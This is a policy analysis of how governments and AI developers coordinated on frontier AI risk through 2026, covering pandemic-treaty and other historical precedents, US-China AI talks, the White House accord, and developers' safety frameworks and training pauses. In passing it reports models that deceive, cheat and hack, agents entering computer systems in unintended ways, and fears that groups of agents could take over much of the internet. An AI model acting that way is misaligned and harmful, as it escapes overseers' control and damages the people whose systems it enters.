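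The precaution also took protection away from others, because while doses were scarce, each extra one for a rich country meant one fewer for everybody else. A backup system at a hospital, by contrast, leaves other hospitals no worse off. Self-protection can therefore reduce a country's interest in cooperating and also give countries left unprotected a reason to distrust the next agreement.

WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, as the Omicron variant was spreading, and adopted the text in May 2025. Malay Mail's *Pandemic treaty talks deadlocked, leaving world 'largely unprepared', WHO warned* (2026) reports that the members left out the hardest part to finish the rest. That part, now an annex, covers how countries share dangerous pathogens and who receives the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Countries cannot ratify the treaty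 until the annex is complete, so it does not yet bind anyone.

Developing countries want drug companies to sign enforceable contracts before they receive pathogen samples or genetic data. Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that developed countries have resisted this and pressed for rapid sharing, which some proposals would open to anonymous users. The Greek outlet LiFO's *Ο κόσμος «απροετοίμαστος» για την επόμενη πανδημία καθώς οι χώρες δεν συμφωνούν* reports that several European countries think compulsory terms could discourage research. The African countries have proposed keeping samples and data in national or regional hands, so that a manufacturer would need an agreement with the supplier as well as a contract with WHO.

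In May 2026 the annual assembly of WHO members again failed to settle the matter, even though WHO was then responding to a new Ebola outbreak. The negotiating group opened its ninth formal meeting on 2 November. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said at the meeting that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On 13 November the members committed to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

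The delay fits Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition and supports Fearon's view that states bargain hardest over terms they expect to be held to. But in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), Anne-Claire Amprou, who co-chaired the original talks, warns that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who began them. The United States announced its withdrawal from WHO while the talks were under way. Some countries sent 20 to 25 experts, while African countries might have only one or two and had to combine their efforts.

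Covid-19 was far deadlier than Chernobyl and harmed almost every country, yet governments have taken longer to reach an agreement in response. One reason may be that the 1986 conventions dealt with information and voluntary help, while the pandemic annex covers who gets scarce medicines and what companies must give up. Disputes over whether the virus came from an animal or a research laboratory also damaged trust between China and the United States.

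### Agreements before any disaster

Governments have sometimes reached agreements without a disaster. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to keep military activity out of Antarctica and to let one another inspect their stations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The Cuban missile crisis may have helped bring about that treaty, but no disaster in space had occurred.

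These treaties show that governments can reach agreement without a shock, but they don't disprove Aizenman's comparison of costs and benefits. No country had a profitable industry or a military base it depended on in either place, so each mostly gave up something it had not started to use. Frontier AI developers already earn billions from the systems an agreement would limit. The Option Space adds that early agreement is harder for AI than it was for Antarctica, because of domestic competition and because AI is increasingly treated as a security matter.

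Preparations for the year 2000 are another example. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments repaired their systems in advance, and national coordinators met at the United Nations in December 1998 to exchange information. American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado over the New Year so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for a missile attack.

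Two features made this unusually easy. Everyone knew the exact date of the danger, much as some of Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew the exact threshold. Each owner also benefited from repairing its own computers, whatever others did. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was always small.

### How far the cases can be trusted

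The table has only eight cases, but five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, so many different rules would fit the same history. The Option Space calls its conditions a rough map and acknowledges that they overlap.

Hindsight makes it harder to tell which conditions lead to agreements. Writers now credit Soviet openness under Mikhail Gorbachev for the quick agreement after Chernobyl. If the talks had failed, they could have blamed Cold War hostility, which was equally real. A condition such as aligned political interests predicts little unless someone can measure it before the outcome is known.

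Famous cases are also a biased sample. Suppose that 100 shocks occur and 10 lead to an agreement. If people remember 8 of those 10 but only 12 of the other 90, the success rate among the cases they remember will be 40 per cent instead of 10 per cent. Matejova's *Silver Linings*, for example, uses the Torrey Canyon, Santa Barbara and Exxon Valdez oil spills to argue that disasters can change institutions. These are among the most influential spills in recent history, so they can't show how often disasters have this effect.

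A larger sample gives less reason for optimism. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries between 2007 and 2015. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk, such as early warning and education. The study found no evidence that scores improved more in countries that had suffered more floods, storms and other natural disasters than usual, or more severe ones.

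The relationship between the severity of a country's disasters and its progress on risk reduction was very weak and slightly negative, whether severity was measured by deaths, people affected or economic losses. Individual countries differed greatly. Chile and Japan are both rich and had suffered comparable disasters relative to their own past, but Chile's average risk reduction score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt says researchers need to understand the political aftermath of disasters to explain when countries learn from them.

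Self-reported scores could hide some improvement, because a government that has just handled a disaster badly may rate itself more harshly. Eight years is also a short time for reform, and few of these disasters were as shocking as Chernobyl.

The study of 85 countries covers national policy, not treaties. A government can change its own flood defences on its own, but a treaty needs many governments to agree, so shocks may produce treaties even less reliably. But a government that suffers from a neighbour's accident has a reason to negotiate, which a local flood would not give it.

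## Agreements on AI among governments and companies, 2023 to 2026

Governments issued their first joint statements on frontier AI before it had caused a serious accident. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and six American companies had promised to hire outside auditors. None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

### Summits and first talks

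In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, by accident or through deliberate misuse. The declaration was not binding and provided no staff to carry it out. But Britain and the United States founded their AI Safety Institutes around the same time, and governments commissioned regular expert reports on the risks.

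The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to restraint. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. But each company chose its own level, judged its own models and could rewrite its policy later. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

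Later summits focused less on danger. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that China signed. A year later, dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, they issued no joint statement and started no joint project. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American limits on chip exports. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry department that handles relations with North America, while the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. China seemed to want the talks to steady the wider relationship,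 whereas the United States treated them as a way to manage particular risks.

In November 2024, at a regional summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on a limit to what AI may do. But the United States had to change little, because it had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and neither government offered the other a way to verify compliance. According to Geopolitechs, after Trump returned to office, Washington showed little interest in safety talks, and negotiations with China about AI mostly concerned chips and computing power.

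### From Mythos to the incident channel

That changed in spring 2026. In April Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington, and within two months the Trump administration had taken two steps on AI safety, one with China and one with American developers.

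Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them to a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described Mythos as a sudden jump in capability, said the two countries would discuss how to keep such models away from non-state actors. This was an easier place to start than the race between the two countries, because neither government loses to the other by keeping a powerful model from terrorists or criminal gangs.

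On 2 June Trump signed an order asking American developers to give the government up to 30 days to test their most powerful models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and companies lobbied for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The White House had cancelled a signing in May after Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned that the measure would slow American companies in the race with China. The final order is voluntary, and KIOS's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that it expressly bars its use to create a compulsory licence.

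At trade talks in New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident channel to Vice-Premier He Lifeng, through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that American officials kept export controls on chips out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to revisit them. China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

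Both governments announced the channel on 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. They also planned a further dialogue on AI in November and a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share. Trump told reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

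Bessent said in November that the two countries were still establishing the channel, and he also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This agreement would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to a much wider set of decisions, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

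### Developers ask for a slower pace

The Hugging Face intrusion became public in July 2026. Later that month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. An early count found 1,171 signatures, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* soon reported 1,293. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

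People with different views could sign the letter because it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the tools before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, said the effort would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

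Amodei went further on 12 September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the improvement of their models now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what a large group of agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

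He also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He thought this objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could study these problems directly. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, each harder than the one before. In the first, each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Such an agreement needs government support, partly because the law restricts some kinds of coordination between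 competitors. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Other chief executives mostly supported the general idea. Sam Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this does not endorse any particular policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models can prevent misuse, but it also hides a developer's progress from its rivals, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model hidden progress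 makes pacing harder to sustain.

Neither government welcomed the plan. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance. Amodei had given such critics some grounds for this view by writing in the same essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. The Soviet Union had been similarly suspicious of the Baruch Plan.

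American critics suspected a different motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for slowing down. A leading company can gain from a limit on everyone's pace, because its rivals then find it harder to catch up. That is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the limit, though it doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

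In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. An American law could not bind Chinese developers, and in Gan's model some rules that slow only the leader near the end of a race make a global catastrophe more likely. Whether Amodei's limits would have this effect depends on when they start to slow the leader and how close the nearest rival is by then.

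### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signers as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's Altman, who had promised outside evaluators earlier that month, did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

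The two-page accord has four parts. Companies monitor their models during training and use, including for signs that a model is entering computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty or penalty. It also does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

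The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, which each company writes for itself. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

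The accord includes something close to the first of Amodei's three steps but not the other two. Auditors can still make a later agreement on pacing easier to enforce, because enforcement would require people inside each company who know what it is building. How much auditors can do will depend on their access. A company could satisfy the accord by showing an auditor its paperwork, while Amodei wants evaluators to follow the training itself.

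| Agreement | In writing? | Binding? | Who staffs it? | In use by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Yes | No | Nobody permanently | Later summits followed it |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Yes | No | The companies | Many companies published policies |
| Biden-Xi nuclear statement, November 2024 | Yes | No | Nobody | No means of checking |
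| US-China AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | In official announcements | No | Officials from both governments | Begun, according to Bessent |
| US testing order, June 2026 | Yes | Not on developers | Federal agencies | In force, but developers can decline |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | In official announcements | No | No staff announced | Still in preparation in mid-November |
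| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes, signed | No | Company teams and auditors | First deadlines at the end of December |
| Shenzhen promises, November 2026 | In China's account | No | Nobody | Action plan still to come |

### Did danger bring governments together?

Aizenman's theory predicts that cooperation deepens once a severe shared threat looks close, and the order of events in 2026 partly fits this. The Trump administration had shown little interest in safety talks with China until shortly after the Mythos announcement. The accord came 70 days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, and the accord's passage on models that enter other systems describes that kind of incident.

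The June order is the best evidence that alarm changed policy. No summit or trade deadline required it, and it reversed the administration's approach, since Trump had scrapped Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. But an order addressed to a government's own companies is little evidence of whether alarm would make that government accept limits together with a rival.

Mythos was an unusual warning because no disaster had occurred. Officials reacted to what a developer had learned about its own model. This is consistent with the laboratory experiments, in which precise information about a danger raised contributions more reliably than repeated losses did.

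Scheduled diplomacy explains at least as much of the record between the United States and China as AI incidents do. The Bletchley summit, the first bilateral talks and the nuclear statement did not follow any serious AI incident. Bessent proposed the incident channel four days before Xi arrived in Washington, when both governments wanted results to announce and a tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November. The White House's list of results, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also included Chinese purchases of American coal, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and two pandas for Atlanta. Public pressure over the Australian breach cannot have prompted Bessent's proposal, because Australia announced the breach three days after he made it.

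AI incidents seem to have influenced what the leaders discussed, and their summit schedule determined when they announced it. If so, a serious incident between summits or during a trade dispute might lead to no announcement for months. The record is too short to separate the effects of incidents from those of the schedule with any confidence.

The theory is more accurate about the depth of agreements. They became more specific between 2023 and 2026, from a general declaration to an incident channel and named deadlines for audits, but none requires a government or a developer to give up much. Amodei's forecast suggests one reason. Damage of $300 billion would be about 1 per cent of American GDP, while cooperation in the earlier example cost 1.5 per cent, so even a certain loss of this size wouldn't justify it, though it would easily justify a telephone line. Amodei expects the possible damage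 to keep growing, but a government won't pay more unless it believes this forecast.

Another reason Trump gives is that the United States is ahead, by his estimate a year or more, and that a leader does not open up its technology to others. Yet a lead also makes restraint safer. In Gan's example, a six-month lead gives the United States about 12 months to respond to a secret advance. If China still got 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion, the same formula would give about 24 months for a one-year lead. Trump's estimate, if correct, is therefore a reason to negotiate early, because a country that waits until its rival has nearly caught up will have less time to discover cheating.

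### What rivalry allows

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He told a panel that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. Each country then has a reason to reject a freeze, because the United States doesn't want to give up its advantage and China doesn't want to make that advantage permanent.

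Accusations of copying make this worse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, that is, to train their own models on the American models' answers. China called the accusation groundless, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). A detailed incident report could reveal how a model works or where its defences are weak, so a government that suspects its rival of copying will want to report as little as possible.

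Export controls cause a similar difficulty. China wants more access to advanced chips, which is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer in return for restraint. American officials left chips out of the September talks, and two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen in November, his Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the trade board the two countries set up in May also leaves out AI and advanced semiconductors. Negotiators must therefore seek a bargain on AI without the subjects on which each side could most easily offer the other something it wants.

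Even a channel that both governments want may not work when it is needed. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Without domestic reporting, a government may not know about an incident that it should tell the other about.

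Suppose an American AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Chinese officials at first see a 30 per cent chance that the shutdown was deliberate. They expect a prompt call in 80 per cent of accidents but in only 40 per cent of deliberate attacks, since some attackers would pretend it was an accident. A call lowers their estimate to about 18 per cent. If no call comes, it rises to about 56 per cent. So if the American government stayed silent only because the company had not yet told it about the accident, Chinese officials would suspect it more than if the channel had never existed. If a call were equally likely after an attack or an accident, it would not change their estimate. It would then need to come with evidence that an attacker could not easily fake, such as the agent's logs.

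Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued to Lim and Kok, however, that the two sides could set up the channel without trusting each other, as long as they recognised that they share certain weaknesses. Named contacts, agreed categories of incidents and emergency procedures would help each side find out what had happened before it misjudged the other's intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline on much the same basis in 1963, when they trusted each other very little.

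Optimists also expect small agreements to lead to larger ones. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest result could be a foundation for later cooperation. Nuclear agreements developed this way after Chernobyl, though the convention on safety came eight years after the one on warnings. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Fudan University (2026) was similarly optimistic about the May summit because it had brought AI into the regular dialogue between the two governments.

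Competing companies have shown they can act together quickly when their interests align. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their discoveries in cryptography, then announced them in a joint statement, and both withheld their methods. Careless publication by either company would have harmed the other, and neither had to slow its research.

### Preparing an agreement before the crisis

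If fear makes governments willing to sign agreements, they could draft much of the text beforehand. Central banks did something similar when they made their swap lines permanent.

In March 2026 Chatham House, a research institute in London, proposed that governments negotiate arrangements for an AI crisis in advance. They would put these into effect when an agreed event occurs. The arrangements might specify, for example, who may ask a developer to shut down a model, how long the shutdown lasts and what evidence the developer has to share.

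A text prepared in advance could make an agreement worthwhile that would otherwise come too late. In the earlier example, a late agreement cost 1.5 per cent of GDP but lowered the probability of losing 10 per cent of GDP only from 40 to 30 per cent, a benefit of 1 per cent. If a prepared text let governments act soon enough to lower the probability to 15 per cent, the benefit would be 2.5 per cent, and signing would be worthwhile. Preparation would cost little in quiet years. If the arrangement had a 10 per cent chance of taking effect in a given year, its expected cost would be 0.15 per cent of GDP a year instead of 1.5.

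The hard part is defining the event that puts the arrangement into effect. Governments could dispute for weeks whether an incident was "serious", but it would be harder to dispute whether a model was running on computers its developer did not control. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation held when players knew the threshold and mostly failed when they knew only that it lay within a wide range. A narrow definition is easier to apply, though it may miss a danger that nobody foresaw. Signatories would also still face the temptation to defect that Rotemberg and Saloner described, because a crisis that follows a breakthrough makes the breakthrough more valuable to whoever keeps it.

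The researcher Mengesha has proposed standing venues where the parties can coordinate on an incident without first having to create a forum. Such a venue could keep a list of contacts, hold exercises and let developers compare the traces of an attack. If investigators at Hugging Face and OpenAI had already been sharing records, they might have traced the July attack sooner. But OpenAI could not have used a venue to warn Australia of a breach it had not yet found.

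Even those who contribute nothing benefit from such a venue, so each party would like the others to fund it. Competitors also need to know that they may legally share information there. A venue can spread a warning within hours, but it cannot make a developer stop training a model or release its logs, and rival governments may refuse to send staff who know anything important.

The most far-reaching proposals are draft treaties that take effect in stages and include exit conditions. In the first stage, countries might only report incidents. In the second, they would admit inspectors and count advanced chips, and in the third, they would limit the most dangerous AI development. Exit conditions state when a limit ends, such as when safety research has met an agreed test, or when a party may leave, such as when another party has cheated. Countries could start with the least demanding measures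 and develop ways to verify compliance before they had to rely on them.

An end date can also speed up the bargaining. In Fearon's model, states hold out for better terms partly because the terms will last. If the better deal is worth 1 a year and both sides discount the future at 10 per cent, winning it is worth 10 for a permanent treaty but only about 2.6 for a three-year one. If the loss from waiting is the same in both cases, the average delay in the earlier example falls from a year to about three months. But the parties have to bargain again when the treaty runs out, and one of them may be much stronger by then.

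Exit conditions need care. If leaving is too easy, a country can use a minor violation as an excuse to restart development at the most convenient time, but if leaving takes too long, the threat to restart is a weaker deterrent. In Gan's example, support for a pause ends eight months earlier if a country needs two months to resume development after an alarm. A treaty that required two months of consultation before anyone could leave would have much the same effect. A draft treaty also cannot decide for governments when to move from inspections to limits, a step that both the United States and China have so far refused to take.

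## Precautions that companies and governments take alone

A developer can tighten its safeguards without its rivals' agreement, and a government can prepare its hospitals and power companies for AI failures without agreement from other countries. Who a precaution protects depends on which risk it reduces. Careful testing makes a developer less likely to cause an incident, which helps people everywhere but does not protect the developer from other developers' models. Repairing software makes its owner less likely to be harmed by an incident, and a backup system limits the owner's losses if one happens.

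| Measure | What it lowers | Does it work against an incident that starts abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a developer's own models | Chance of causing an incident | No |
| Delaying one's own training | Chance of causing an incident | No, unless foreign rivals slow down too |
| Guarding model weights | Chance of causing an incident through a thief | It stops foreign thieves but not models built abroad |
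| Safety laws for developers | Chance of causing an incident | Only if the foreign developer does business in the country |
| Limited release of a risky model | Chance of causing an incident, and early users' chance of being hit | Yes, for early users who repair their systems |
| Export controls | Chance of being hit | Partly, by slowing some foreign developers |
| Repairing software and replacing weak cryptography | Chance of being hit | Yes |
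| Backup systems, manual procedures and emergency plans | Loss when hit | Yes |

Most of what developers and lawmakers have done so far concerns the chance of causing an incident.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and the safeguards it would then need. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would block requests for that help and guard the model's weights more closely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

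Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026 and gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer trials produced results. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, no company could achieve the strictest safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

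Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its rivals. If it clearly leads, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained that risk, it will delay until it does at least as well. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to race is greatest.

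The second promise is also hard to trigger. If Anthropic has four such competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being able to show that its safeguards are strong, the chance that all four can do so is only about 41 per cent. In later revisions, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and in the July version it wrote that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

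OpenAI has a different escape clause. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI introduced it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic had a similar provision and objects that such clauses loosen a commitment without making anyone better prepared for an accident.

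Relaxing a safeguard makes some sense when an attacker can avoid it by using another model. Suppose two developers' models each refuse 95 per cent of attackers, independently of one another. An attacker who tries both gets help about 10 per cent of the time. If the second developer then releases a model that refuses only half, the figure rises to 52.5 per cent. The first developer's safeguards now prevent less harm than before, but still a good deal. If the first developer responds by lowering its own refusal rate to 80 per cent, the attacker gets help 60 per cent of the time. On these numbers, OpenAI would find it hard to meet its own condition about overall risk, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

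Critics of Anthropic's decision mostly accused it of breaking its word. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". But one commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* online recalled that Anthropic's employees had never described the original pledge as depending on what other companies did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently later.

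A broken promise can also make later cooperation harder. In the coordination game described earlier, a party holds back if it thinks its rival is more than one third likely to do the same. If withdrawing the promise lowers that estimate from 40 to 30 per cent, the party races instead. In its defence, Anthropic says its framework achieved much of what one company could. The company put the safeguards for its third safety level in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version.

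### Delays without an agreement

Developers slowed some of their work in 2026, although no law or treaty required it. After announcing Mythos in April, Anthropic gave access to about 200 organisations, including the US government, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software first. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that the model had uncovered thousands of such weaknesses.

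OpenAI stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company described the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Smaller runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring takes about 20 per cent more computing power. If the monitoring covered a whole training run, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks on the same chips.

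On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company was moving dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, and has paused the general release of new advanced models.

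How long a company can delay depends on its lead. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are no more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up 12 to 23 per cent of a 6- to 12-month lead. Gan's one-sided pause could also last only as long as the leader stayed ahead.

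Anthropic's Mythos gives a rough idea of how much time a limited release can provide. On 1 September, about five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two companies used different tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that organisations outside Anthropic's programme had a few months before another company had a model with comparable skills.

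OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, because AI can for now help defenders more than attackers. Suppose the organisations in such a programme repair half of their remaining weaknesses every two months. If a dangerous rival model appears after four months, they would have a quarter of their weaknesses left. An organisation outside the programme would still have all of its weaknesses, except for flaws in shared software that the makers have repaired for everybody.

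Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for its training run, and that only the company decides when its safety work is finished. It still argues that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's share prospectus in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Amodei writes that outside evaluators have since begun working inside the company. They could confirm such dates if Anthropic lets them publish what they see.

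The disagreement about how much a delay achieves is harder to settle. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research immediately, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If he is right, a company or country acting alone can delay only for as long as its lead lasts, which would be too short. If a year or two would be enough, as Amodei has suggested, the United States could achieve more of the necessary delay by itself.

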